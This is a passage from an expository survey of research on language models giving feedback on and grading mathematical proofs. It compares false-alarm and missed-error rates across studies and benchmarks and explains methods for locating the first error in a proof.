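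Adding the two rates shows how much of the difference between models is skill and how much is a tendency to reject steps. A model that called a random 30% of steps incorrect would have an over-rejection rate of 30% and an over-validation rate of 70%, and the two would add up to 100% whatever share it rejected. Llama's rates add up to more than 97%, so it could hardly tell valid alternatives from incorrect steps. The sums for Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral lie between 80% and 86%. GPT-4.1 did best, but its rates still add up to about two-thirds.

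The Llama figures are especially uncertain because they come from fewer than 50 cases. The margin of error for the other models is 5 to 8 percentage points.

The three sets of information represent three kinds of tutor. The "peer" received only the optimal next step. The "teacher" also received the rule that produces it and the statements it follows from. The "judge" received everything the teacher had, plus the peer's comment to review. Yasir, Tithi and colleagues (2026) had already used the same three conditions in *When Verification Hurts*.

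Giving the models more information made almost no difference overall. The choice of model explained over 95% of the variation in how well steps were classified, and the information condition explained less than 1%. The effect on individual models was inconsistent. When given the rule and the supporting statements, o3's F1 for recognising valid alternatives rose from 0.48 to 0.55, but Qwen's fell from 0.58 to 0.42.

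The difficulty of the steps did not explain the false alarms either. The valid alternatives that models rejected were on average slightly simpler than the ones they accepted, although the difference was not statistically significant. Models were most likely to reject valid steps when the proof was within two steps of its conclusion. Yasir and colleagues conclude that the models were comparing the student's step with the one in the prompt instead of checking whether it followed. Consistent with this, when a student's step was valid, comments from the teacher and judge conditions often steered the student back to the step in the prompt.

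Every condition in the study gave the models the expert's next step, so they could recognise optimal steps by matching symbols. This probably explains why all seven models were almost perfect at recognising them. The study therefore cannot show how many false alarms the same models would raise without an answer to compare against.

Its other main weakness is that the models wrote the steps instead of students. Each model judged its own work, so the models were judging different steps. Some of the 95% of variation that the study attributes to the choice of model may therefore come from differences in the steps rather than in how the models judged them. A model may also accept its own mistake for the same reason that it made it, which would inflate over-validation. The models are also old, dating from 2024 and 2025. The trade-off between the two errors is likely to persist in newer models,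 but the particular rates should not be applied to them.

### Objections to official solutions

Checking solutions that are supposed to be right is a simple way to look for false alarms, since few of their steps should be wrong.

This was one reason Gohr and colleagues ran o4-mini on official solutions from a first-year course at Imperial. Most of the spurious objections came from missing context. Besides the questions of prime factorisation and axiom numbering already mentioned, the model objected to solutions that used earlier lemmas or rules for cancelling terms, because the prompt did not say these were available.

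In one case, the model criticised a solution for not treating plus and minus infinity as numbers. In a first course in analysis they are not numbers, and nobody would think to say so. The researchers call this the only clearly unhelpful comment, but add that it too may be a matter of context. If so, a list of permitted theorems would not have been enough to prevent it, and the prompt would also have needed to state which numbers the course uses.

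The test also shows that a comment can be both a false alarm and a useful remark. Gohr and colleagues list two of the solutions that relied on earlier lemmas twice, once among the objections caused by missing context and once among the cases where the model helpfully supplied a step that the solution had left out. Such a comment is a false alarm for a student who knows the lemma, but it supplies a missing step for a reader who doesn't.

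The team has since become more optimistic. Its slides, *Using Generative AI to Give Feedback on Mathematical Proofs* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2025), list verbosity and "overcriticality" as the system's main weaknesses and add "now mostly fixed!" The slides are dated 31 October 2025 but are probably later than the team's January 2026 paper, because the programme for Imperial College London's conference *Advancing Feedback Practice with GenAI*, scheduled for 23 April 2026, lists a talk by Lawn with almost the same title.

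In support, the slides cite two years of use and the system's extension to all first-year lectures in pure mathematics. They also describe a workflow that should reduce false alarms. One stage compares the student's proof with a solution prepared in advance, and a later stage uses that analysis and the course context to write the comment. But the slides give no false alarm rate from before or after the changes. Continued use shows that the staff find the system worthwhile, but they could do so even if it raised a fair number of false alarms. Running the current version on the same official solutions would test the claim more directly.

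### Changing the instructions

Sapkota and Murshed (July 2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested newer models on 28 students' answers to seven questions from a discrete mathematics exam at the University of Wisconsin–Green Bay. Some questions asked for proofs, and others covered topics such as probability, the Euclidean algorithm and shortest paths.

The models first graded under a baseline policy that required explicit evidence and complete justification. In early runs, they took off too many marks and failed to credit valid partial reasoning. The researchers therefore added a lenient policy, which gives credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation but forbids the models to assume reasoning the student did not write. The table gives the average difference from the human mark, in points, under each policy.

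| Model | Per question, baseline | Per question, lenient | Exam total, baseline | Exam total, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

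The lenient policy brought every model's marks closer to the human marks, by 15% to 24% per question and by 20% to 37% on the exam total, but the remaining errors are large. Judging from the study's figures, the totals given by human graders spanned only about 30 points, so an average error of 8 points could move a student far up or down the class ranking.

These averages ignore the direction of each error, but the totals give some indication of it. If a model marked one question too high and another too low, the errors would partly cancel in the student's total. Under the baseline policy, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking had an average error of 2.29 points per question over seven questions, which would add up to 16.03 points if nothing cancelled. Its average error on the total was 15.96, so almost all its errors for any one student must have been in the same direction. Its marks were probably too low,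 since leniency reduced the errors. But some of the totals may be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error on the total is more than seven times its average error per question, and a missing score for one student does not seem to explain the whole excess.

Leniency raised the marks but did not make the models better at identifying which students had done well. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation between its totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. On the last question, its average error grew from 2.61 points to 2.93 and its correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.08. A model that had stopped marking valid steps as errors should have ranked the students better. These results look more like a general rise in marks, which corrects the average but leaves many individual misjudgements.

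The study also doesn't show that the models were wrong to be strict. Sapkota and Murshed had only one human mark for each answer, so a generous marker would make any careful model look harsh. They also devised the lenient policy after seeing the baseline run, and they warn that it can give credit for missing reasoning. To guard against this, they suggest requiring the model to point to the passage in the student's answer that earns each mark.

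Other evidence suggests that strictness depends on the model and the prompt. Ospanov and colleagues found that, given the same instructions, some models gave marks well above the experts' and others gave marks below them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a marker built on o3 whose marks were more than one point too high on 10.8% of competition proofs and more than one point too low on 12.2%. Those proofs were written by language models, which tend to write out more steps than students do, so a strict marker may have had fewer missing steps to penalize.

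An automatic marker can agree closely with experts on average and still reject valid work. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the automatic marker's average marks for 14 models correlated with experts' at 0.96 on easier olympiad-style problems and 0.93 on harder ones, but on individual proofs it was sometimes "overly punitive for unconventional yet correct solutions". Averaging over many proofs hides these errors, which still matter to a student who gets feedback on a single proof.

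### Why models object to valid work

At least four different things produce false alarms, and they call for different remedies. None of these studies counts how many come from each.

Sometimes the objection is mathematically false. One of the difficult cases that Gohr and colleagues wrote asks for a proof that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. The sample answer uses the fact that every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. There are infinitely many primes, so at least one of these remainders must occur infinitely often. If it is 1, adding 5 to each of those primes gives infinitely many multiples of 6. If it is 5, adding 7 does the same.

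GPT-4.1 rejected this valid proof. It wrote that the student had not justified the claim that one kind or the other is infinite, because both are. But if both are infinite, then at least one is, so the student's claim holds. The model then advised the student to add 3 to primes that leave a remainder of 3, and wrote that there are infinitely many of those. The only such prime is 3 itself, since every number with that remainder is divisible by 3, so the suggested proof cannot work.

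GPT-4.1's error began with the mark scheme it had written for the exercise before reading the proof. The scheme recommended approaches that fail. The other two models tested, o4-mini and GPT-5, accepted the proof. The scheme from o4-mini listed Dirichlet's theorem as the expected method, but the model still accepted the student's simpler argument as sufficient.

All three models failed on a harder question about RSA, a common encryption method. An eavesdropper knows the public key and a hash of the first 1,000 binary digits of the private key. A hash is a short value that is easy to compute from the digits but practically impossible to reverse. The task is to determine how much of the private key the eavesdropper can learn. The sample answer, written in German, shows that the public key narrows the first half of the private key down to about 65,000 candidates. The eavesdropper can then hash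 each candidate and keep the one that matches.

The student's answer is right apart from a small overstatement about the last few digits. Each model nevertheless told the student that the eavesdropper learns nothing because nobody can reverse a hash, although the student's method never reverses one. The models had reached the same wrong answer when they wrote their mark schemes, so they treated the correct answer as a mistake. A more lenient policy or a list of course conventions would not have helped. Gohr and colleagues suggest preparing the mark scheme in advance with the strongest model available and having a person review it.

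**Unknown conventions.** Some false alarms would be fair objections in a course with different conventions. Writing a course's conventions into the prompt is harder than it seems, because many of them are customs that no handout records. The Princeton prompt included the mark scheme and a full solution, but o3-mini still flagged missing steps that students there routinely leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend that a marking tool display such conventions and let teaching assistants edit them.

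**Excess strictness.** A model can have the course's conventions and still fault a proof for leaving out detail they don't require, or treat a trivial omission as a serious gap. In the proof about four consecutive integers, a strict marker might accept the rule for divisibility by 6 but fault step 2 because the student did not say which integer is even, although this omission does not affect the argument. An instructor can distinguish strictness from a missing convention by adding the convention to the prompt and running the model again. If the objection remains, the problem is the standard the model applies. The lenient policy in the Wisconsin exam was meant to relax that standard, with the mixed results described above.

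**Padding.** Models sometimes accept a proof and then add minor criticisms. o4-mini called the proof about multiples of 6 "entirely sufficient", then made three suggestions for tightening it. Gohr and colleagues thought one might be useful and considered the others nitpicking. GPT-5 called the same proof essentially complete and rigorous, but asked for a note that adding 5 to different primes gives different sums. Across their tests, the researchers saw less padding from reasoning models than from others.

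The instructions may encourage false alarms. The Princeton prompt called for a few sentences from o3-mini on how the student could improve each answer, even when there was nothing to improve. Teaching assistants who later compared the comments found the model's feedback on correct work too long. One disagreed with its request for more explanation: "The steps are pretty clear." A prompt that lets the model reply that no changes are needed would at least not push it to find a fault. A word limit can also help, though Gohr and colleagues caution that it may cut explanations that students need.

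Suggesting an unnecessary addition to a valid proof counts as a false alarm if the wording implies that the proof has a gap. "You could also mention that the sums are different" doesn't imply this, but GPT-5 wrote that the addition would make the proof "fully watertight", which does. An experienced mathematician would recognise the addition as a matter of taste, but a first-year student may not know whether the proof would lose marks without it.

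## Errors and gaps that models miss

A student can at least reread and defend a step that a model wrongly flags, but has no reason to recheck a flawed proof that the model accepts.

### How an invalid proof gets past a reader

Step 4 of the proof about four consecutive integers goes from "divisible by 4 and by 6" to "divisible by 24". A reader could miss the gap for several reasons. The conclusion is true, so anyone who checks only whether 24 divides the product will find nothing wrong. The proof is short and tidy, and fluent writing can be mistaken for sound reasoning. A reader who knows why the theorem holds may silently supply the missing fact about the even integers. Another may share the student's belief that a number divisible by two others is always divisible by their product.

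A model may also detect a flaw but treat it as minor. Its comment may still mention the flaw, so a generous mark does not prove that the model missed anything.

### Seven models as judges

The largest test of these errors uses proofs that models wrote. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write a proof for each of 272 problems from ten fields, at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight people with doctoral-level training marked the proofs. Two of them read each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

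The scale has six marks between 0 and 1. A mark of 0.9 means the proof is right apart from a small oversight, such as an unexplained fact, while 0.75 means it contains one isolated mistake. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of all the proofs. Below, "sound" describes proofs that meet this pass mark and "flawed" describes those that don't.

Seven models then marked the same proofs under two mark schemes. One of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, had also written some of the proofs. The expert scheme lets a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific scheme requires fuller derivations and penalises advanced theorems used without proof. The table gives the results under the course-specific scheme.

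| Judge | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Same verdict as the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 77.9% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 76.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 74.9% |

Every judge accepted at least a third of the flawed proofs. The last column overstates how well the weaker judges do, because a program that accepted every proof would agree with the experts 67.7% of the time. About 32% of the proofs in this set are flawed. The table's rates imply that a proof still has about a 16% chance of being flawed if GPT-5.2 Pro passes it, and about a 26% chance if Llama does.

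A model can come close to the experts' overall pass rate and still misjudge many proofs. Under the expert scheme, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest of any judge to the experts' rate. But it accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones, and these errors largely cancelled out in the total.

### What a more specific mark scheme changed

The course-specific scheme made the judges slightly stricter with both sound and flawed proofs. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 35.1% of flawed proofs instead of 39.6%, but rejected 16.1% of sound ones instead of 12.3%. Because sound proofs were twice as common as flawed ones, DeepSeek-V3 made more wrong verdicts overall. GPT-5.2 Pro's acceptance of flawed proofs fell from 38.0% to 34.4%, and Llama's from 74.8% to 72.1%. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's marks and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

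Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and argue that a judge's own standard for a good proof overrides its instructions. Their experiment doesn't test this cleanly, because the experts marked only with the expert scheme. A judge that followed its instructions and correctly penalised a forbidden theorem could therefore agree with them less. The two schemes can also be very similar. For one algorithms problem, they require nearly the same steps and differ mainly in that one lists tools a student may not use, so a proof that uses none of those tools should get much the same mark under either.

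These figures are therefore of limited use to an instructor who wants to enforce a course's rules. They do suggest that a more detailed grading scheme alone will not make a lenient judge notice bad reasoning.

The judges' leniency also varied by field. In combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging finite sets, Llama's marks averaged 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen's 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the judges reward finite arguments that only look rigorous and require steps in complex analysis that experts take for granted.

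Part of this pattern may come from differences in proof quality between fields. A judge can only mark a proof too high if the proof has lost marks, and combinatorics had many weak proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote passing proofs for only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems. In a field where most proofs are nearly perfect, most of a judge's possible errors are marks that are too low. Comparing how often judges accept flawed proofs in each field would separate their leniency from the quality of the proofs.

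### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Gonzalez and colleagues tested the effect of style by measuring how densely each proof used LaTeX commands and symbols. Denser proofs tended to get higher marks from Qwen (a correlation of 0.17) and Llama (0.16), but not from GPT-5.2 Pro (−0.04). This fits the idea that some models mistake heavy notation for rigour, but a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in marks. The correlations also don't control for proof quality, so the denser proofs may simply have been better.

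The team also checked whether judges favoured proofs from their own family of models, after allowing for the experts' marks and each judge's general strictness. Gemini gave such proofs 0.03 extra, and the effect for the Claude, GPT and DeepSeek families was close to zero or slightly negative. If models missed errors mainly because they would have made the same ones, judges should have been noticeably more lenient with proofs from their own family. But the lack of a large effect doesn't rule out shared mistakes, because models from different companies can have the same misconception.

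A bad proof can pass a model judge even when its conclusion is false. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement, and one submitted proof relied on the claim that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, a standard algebraic property that they lack. The experts gave that proof zero, but nearly every model judge gave 0.9 to proofs of the false statement that relied on invented properties of this kind. A true conclusion might still help a bad proof pass. Measuring its effect would require comparing similar errors in proofs of true and false statements.

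Model judges can identify a flaw and still excuse it in the grade. When a model failed to produce a proof, its submission sometimes contained only the problem and an error message. GPT-5.2 Pro noted that one such submission had no mathematical argument but gave it 0.5 for including the problem and formatting it properly. In another case, it correctly explained why a construction in analysis could not work but still gave half marks.

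Such marks don't count as passes, but Gonzalez and colleagues saw the same thing when the judge could write an analysis before or after its verdict. The analysis often described a serious flaw in a proof that the judge accepted. In the main experiment, the judge had to return a number on its own and explain it afterwards. A feedback tool writes comments instead, so it might tell students about some of the flaws that these judges accepted. The acceptance rates are therefore a reason for caution about automatic verdicts, but they may overstate the share of errors that comments would omit.

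None of these studies directly tested whether models silently fill gaps in proofs. Doing so probably leads models to accept some flawed proofs, because a missing reason often decides whether a proof passes or fails. On one algebra problem, several proofs got 0.75 partly because they never explained why a certain mapping leaves every rational number unchanged. This is true by a standard argument that an expert can supply at once. A judge who treated the omission as a small oversight would give 0.9, which is a pass, and would be counted as accepting a flawed proof. The mathematicians in Weber's study disagreed about the same kind of omission.

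### Errors planted in Olympiad solutions

Ospanov and colleagues planted errors by hand in correct Olympiad solutions, which gave them more control over what a model had to find. Of these errors, 35% were logical gaps and 23% were misapplied theorems. The rest of each solution could stay close to expert writing, so the text around the error was convincing.

When the prompt included the reference solution and mark scheme, 18 of the 20 models marked too high on average, by amounts ranging from 0.26 points out of 7 for one version of DeepSeek-V3.2 to 3.06 for GPT-4o. A model can add two points to a bad proof without calling it correct, so these averages don't measure how often models accept bad proofs. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 2.6 points to solutions that the experts had marked at zero, but it marked perfect solutions correctly.

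One problem concerns sharing out a ring of cupcakes. The correct solution uses Hall's theorem, which gives conditions for a matching to exist, to match people with groups of neighbouring cupcakes. A flawed solution matched people with single cupcakes instead, so it applied the theorem to the wrong objects. The experts gave it 0. GPT-5 Mini gave it an average of 0.75 over 16 attempts when it had only the problem and the flawed solution, and called the faulty matching a fatal flaw. When it also had the reference solution and mark scheme, the average rose to 5.62. It still rejected the way the solution defined the matching, but gave partial credit for invoking Hall's theorem and for the steps that followed.

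Ospanov and colleagues conclude that small models match the solution against each line of the mark scheme, so a bad solution earns points for mentioning the right theorem in the right place. Kimi-K2.5 did the same with another flawed solution to this problem. It listed six major faults without the scheme but gave full marks every time with it. The researchers picked these cases because the differences were unusually large, so they illustrate how this failure happens but don't show how common it is.

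Training can make the marking less generous. The team trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on solutions from other competitions into which Claude Opus 4.6 had inserted errors. When the model had the mark scheme, its average excess fell from 3.23 points to 0.17, and its weighted kappa with the experts rose from 0.02 to 0.23. Without the scheme, kappa rose only from 0.06 to 0.08. The model seems to have learnt to apply a mark scheme more strictly but to have improved little at finding errors unaided.

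### Making the model defend every mark

Having the same model grade a proof repeatedly does little to correct a consistent bias. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, and the most common mark was no more accurate than the mark from a single attempt. Ospanov and colleagues therefore designed MABGrader, a method that forces the model to consider marks it would not have chosen.

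The model first writes the best defence it can of each mark from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge and rates how fair a defence is, from 1 to 5, which the system rescales to a reward between 0 and 1. After one rating for each defence, the system chooses which to rate next by finding the mark g with the highest value of

average reward of g + c × √(2 ln t ÷ N(g)).

Here t is the number of the current round, N(g) is how many times the model has rated the defence of g, and c sets how much the system explores. The square root is large for defences with few ratings, so the system returns to them occasionally, but most ratings go to the strongest candidates. The main experiments used 16 ratings for each solution and c = 0.25.

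The table compares the method's weighted kappa with that of ProofGrader, an earlier marking prompt, when ProofGrader takes the most common of 16 marks.

| Model | ProofGrader | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The average relative gain is 26.4%, but the best of the four models did not improve, and none reached the researchers' threshold of 0.70. For Gemini, MABGrader cut the average excess from 1.38 points to 0.34. Ordinary marking had usually given the flawed cupcake solution 6, while MABGrader gave it 0, based on the argument that applying a valid theorem to the wrong objects earns nothing.

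Most of the improvement seems to come from writing the defences. When Qwen3.5-27B rated every defence five times, with no adaptive choice, it reached a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.57 for the full method. Adaptive choice mainly reduces the number of ratings needed, from 40 to 16.

Some of the gain may also come from a rule that breaks ties in favour of the lower mark. For one solution with an indexing mistake, the model rated the defence of 7 ("a transcription slip") and the defence of 5 (a serious algebraic error) as equally fair, so the system chose 5, which was the experts' mark. This rule will also take marks from valid work. Qwen went from marking 1.81 points too high under ordinary marking to 0.98 too low with this method. The method also needs a reference solution and a mark scheme. Because it produces a mark, an instructor would have to check separately whether the winning defence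 makes good feedback.

### Wrong answers built from true statements

Some wrong answers are hard to catch because almost every sentence in them is true. Gohr and colleagues wrote one for the question about RSA encryption described earlier. It claims that the eavesdropper learns nothing, because nobody can reverse the hash and finding the private key would require factoring a very large number. Both reasons are true, but the conclusion is false because the eavesdropper can hash a list of candidates instead of reversing the hash.

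GPT-4.1 began its feedback by praising the student for recognising that the hash reveals nothing useful. The same misconception also caused the false alarms on the correct answer to this question. A model that treats a hash as useful only to someone who can reverse it will tend to reject the right answer and accept the wrong one.

GPT-5 did better with different instructions that made it analyse the student's answer carefully before writing feedback. It flagged the wrong answer but could not point the student towards the right one. A model can therefore sometimes detect that a conclusion lacks support even when it cannot identify the correct one. This combination of model and instructions scored among the lowest in the team's main test, so anyone choosing a system by that score would have rejected it.

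GPT-5 failed in a related way on a riddle about a population, also from the Imperial tests. It refined the arithmetic of a mathematical model that was wrong from the start. Checking whether each line follows from the previous one will not reveal a mistake in how the student set up the problem, so the reader also has to compare the setup with the question.

### Do these results apply to students' proofs?

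In *Can AI Grade Mathematical Proofs?*, Carter, Friedman and Tavakoli report a 2025 study at Bentley University that collected 784 student proofs from five instructors at different institutions. They set out to compare a carefully crafted prompt, of the kind a software developer might write, with the short prompt a student might type into ChatGPT. They give results only for Gemini, without identifying the version, so the paper does not show whether the student's prompt does worse.

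Professors with doctorates in mathematics or statistics marked the proofs for comparison. The table covers 233 proofs.

| Outcome | Proofs |
|---|---|
| Both found the same mistake | 6 |
| Each found a different mistake | 150 |
| Only Gemini found a mistake | 73 |
| Only the human found a mistake | 0 |
| Neither found a mistake | 4 |

Gemini never accepted a proof in which the human marker had found a mistake. But it found a mistake in 229 of the 233 proofs, including 73 of the 77 in which the human found none. Carter and colleagues attributed 35 of those 73 disagreements to errors by Gemini and two to errors by the human. In the other 36, neither was wrong, and Gemini was usually being pedantic or penalising an early slip that the student later corrected.

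Gemini flagged all 156 faulty proofs, but in 150 of them (96%) it named a different kind of mistake from the human marker. These 150 proofs are the hardest to interpret, because a proof can contain several mistakes and both markers may have found real ones. The true rate of missed errors could be anywhere from 0% to 96%. Gemini often flagged grammar and missing sections, while the humans tended to find mistakes later in the proof, so a student could receive a comment about wording but none about the step that fails.

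This is the opposite of the leniency in the tests on Olympiad and model-written proofs, and is closer to the strict marking of student work at Princeton and in Wisconsin. Writing style could explain some of the difference. Models write in complete sentences and standard notation even when their reasoning is wrong, and the planted errors were in polished solutions. Students' proofs are rougher, so a model has more to criticise and less fluent prose to mislead it.

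The tasks differed too. Gonzalez and colleagues' judges returned a mark, while Gemini had to assign mistakes to categories, which may have made it more likely to report one. The mathematics was also much harder in the tests where models were lenient. Models that do poorly on graduate-level arguments may do well on proofs from a first course, so their acceptance rates could be lower there.

Rough writing could also make some errors easier to miss, because a reader who interprets an unclear sentence generously may repair the argument. Gohr and colleagues want their system to try at least as hard as a human would to understand poorly expressed work, and they note that language models are good at recovering a writer's intent. This helps when the student had the right idea. But if the student wrote "two are even, so 8 divides the product", a model might assume that the student knew one of the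 even numbers was a multiple of 4. It would be safer to ask the student to explain the step.

Students' mistakes are also less isolated than planted ones. A student who believes that divisibility by 4 and by 6 gives divisibility by 24 may use that rule throughout an assignment. This gives a model more chances to detect the misconception, but a model that accepts the same rule would miss the error every time. In the propositional logic study by Yasir and colleagues, some models accepted most incorrect steps, but those steps were written by models, so the results don't show how often models accept students' false rules.

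The results here come from models available by about spring 2026, and newer models may miss fewer errors. Better mathematical ability should help most when a model fails to understand the argument, and may help less when it recognises a flaw but passes the proof anyway. Researchers could separate the effect of style from that of difficulty by taking student proofs with known errors, polishing the prose without changing the reasoning, and comparing how often a model catches the error in each version.

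## Finding the right line

Identifying the first error in a proof is harder than rejecting the proof, because a model has to accept every step before the error and then reject the faulty step.

Suppose step 5 is the only error in an eight-step proof, and a reader judges each step independently, flagging a wrong step 90% of the time and a valid one 4% of the time. The reader gives the right verdict on the proof if it flags any step, which happens 92% of the time (1 − 0.96⁷ × 0.1). Its first flag falls on step 5 76% of the time (0.96⁴ × 0.9). In the remaining 16% of cases, where the verdict is right but the first flag is wrong, the student learns that the proof fails but starts by repairing a valid step.

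### The first-error task

Tests of whether a model can locate an error usually give it a problem and a proof divided into numbered steps. The model must output either "correct" or the number of the first step that does not follow from the problem, the earlier steps and accepted background knowledge.

A short example shows how one early error affects the steps after it. A student wants to prove that n² − 1 is even whenever n is odd:

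1. Write n = 2k + 1, where k is an integer.
2. Then n² = 4k² + 2k + 1.
3. So n² − 1 = 2k(2k + 1).
4. This is a multiple of 2, so n² − 1 is even.

Step 2 is wrong, because the square is 4k² + 4k + 1. Step 3 follows from step 2 but is also false. If n is 3, then k is 1, and the two sides are 8 and 6. Step 4 draws a true conclusion from a false equation. A reader who tests the equations with numbers will find two that fail and may well blame step 3.

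Researchers disagree about how to label the steps after the first error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step derived from a mistake as incorrect, and *LeanPRM* (2026) does the same for every step after the first failure. Both would mark steps 3 and 4 wrong. A grading prompt in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), however, does not count valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result as an error. All three would name step 2 as the first error.

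Step 2 also contains a kind of error that is hard to locate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compares steps that cite an inapplicable rule with steps that apply a suitable rule but get the wrong result. Models had more trouble with the second kind, probably because they have to work out the right result before they can check the one given.

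Annotators can disagree even about the first error when a proof never states an assumption it needs. Suppose the student squares correctly but never says that k is an integer. One annotator might blame step 1, which introduces k without saying what it is. Another might blame step 4, the first inference that needs k to be an integer. A third might see no error, because mathematicians routinely write odd numbers this way.

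For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training label worked solutions to mathematics problems. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which three experts never agreed. Among the hardest solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on 80% of those without an error but only 48% of those with one. Discarding the disputed solutions made the labels more reliable, but it also removed cases that a marker in a real course would find difficult.

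Such cases may be common. Of the 4,264 incorrect model-written proofs in *LeanPRM*, the largest group fails first at an unjustified assumption.

### From sorting words to olympiad proofs

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, the first well-known test of this task. It contains a language model's step-by-step answers to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and closing brackets in the right order, but no proofs. Models of the time struggled to find the first mistake in an answer but could often correct the answer once told where the mistake was.

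Reasoning models have since done much better on these puzzles. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that GPT-4 located the first mistake in 44% of the arithmetic answers and o3 in 91%. On word sorting, GPT-4 located it in 35% and o3 in 64%.

ProcessBench applied the task to mathematics, using 3,400 solutions to problems from primary school to olympiad level. Most have a single final answer, so a model that knows the answer can often tell that a solution is wrong without finding the error. However, on the hardest problems, 52% of the solutions with the right final answer still contained an error.

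Hard2Verify is closer to proof marking. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems, 78.5% of which are open-ended. Each score below is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on valid solutions and its accuracy on invalid ones.

| Model | Right verdict | First error, asked directly | First error, after labelling every step |
|---|---|---|---|
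| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 21.3 | 11.9 |

The first and last columns come from the same set of step labels, so they give the fairest comparison. GPT-5 loses 14 points when it has to identify the wrong step as well as reject the solution, and Gemini loses 23. Labelling every step helped the stronger models, but GPT-4.1 did worse. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely.

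GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 at labelling individual steps. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated that part of the test with the newer model in *Reasoning Jury*, and it scored 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5.

### Plain models and FaithSieve

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on two sets of proofs and built a system that gathers formal evidence about individual steps. GPT-4o wrote the proofs without being asked to make mistakes, and doctoral students in mathematics marked the first error in each. One set has 350 proofs for olympiad problems in algebra and number theory. The other has 200 proofs for textbook problems in six university subjects, including linear algebra and real analysis.

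| System | Textbook, binary accuracy | Textbook, exact accuracy | Olympiad, binary accuracy | Olympiad, exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.0% | 75.0% | 88.3% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5% | 70.0% | 82.9% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 64.5% | 89.1% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.0% | 72.0% | 71.1% | 48.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.5% | 61.0% | 76.0% | 53.7% |
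| FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 84.5% | 93.7% | 81.4% |
| FaithSieve with Qwen3.5-9B | 78.5% | 69.5% | 89.1% | 74.0% |

For the plain models, exact accuracy is 8 to 16 points below binary accuracy on the textbook proofs and 12 to 23 points below on the olympiad proofs. With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve narrows the gap from 12 points to 8 on the textbook proofs and from 16 to 12 on the olympiad proofs.

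FaithSieve first instructs a model to split each step into smaller moves without correcting anything. For every move, it records what the proof has established so far and what remains to be proved. The model then scores how suspicious each move looks. The system selects the earliest suspicious move and up to six moves before it for closer checking, since a mistake may become visible only later. On the olympiad set, it selected about a third of the moves.

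The system turns each selected move into an explicit claim. If the proof introduces a new fact, the claim is that the fact follows from what came before. If the proof splits into cases, the claim is that the cases cover every possibility. A small program checks plain arithmetic, and a model translates the other claims into Lean. Another check scores how faithful the translation is, from 0 to 1:

S = √(P × C) × H.

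P measures how well the translation keeps the assumptions, C how well it keeps the conclusion, and H how well it keeps the overall meaning, such as the direction of an implication. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a translation that loses the conclusion entirely gets 0 even if it keeps everything else.

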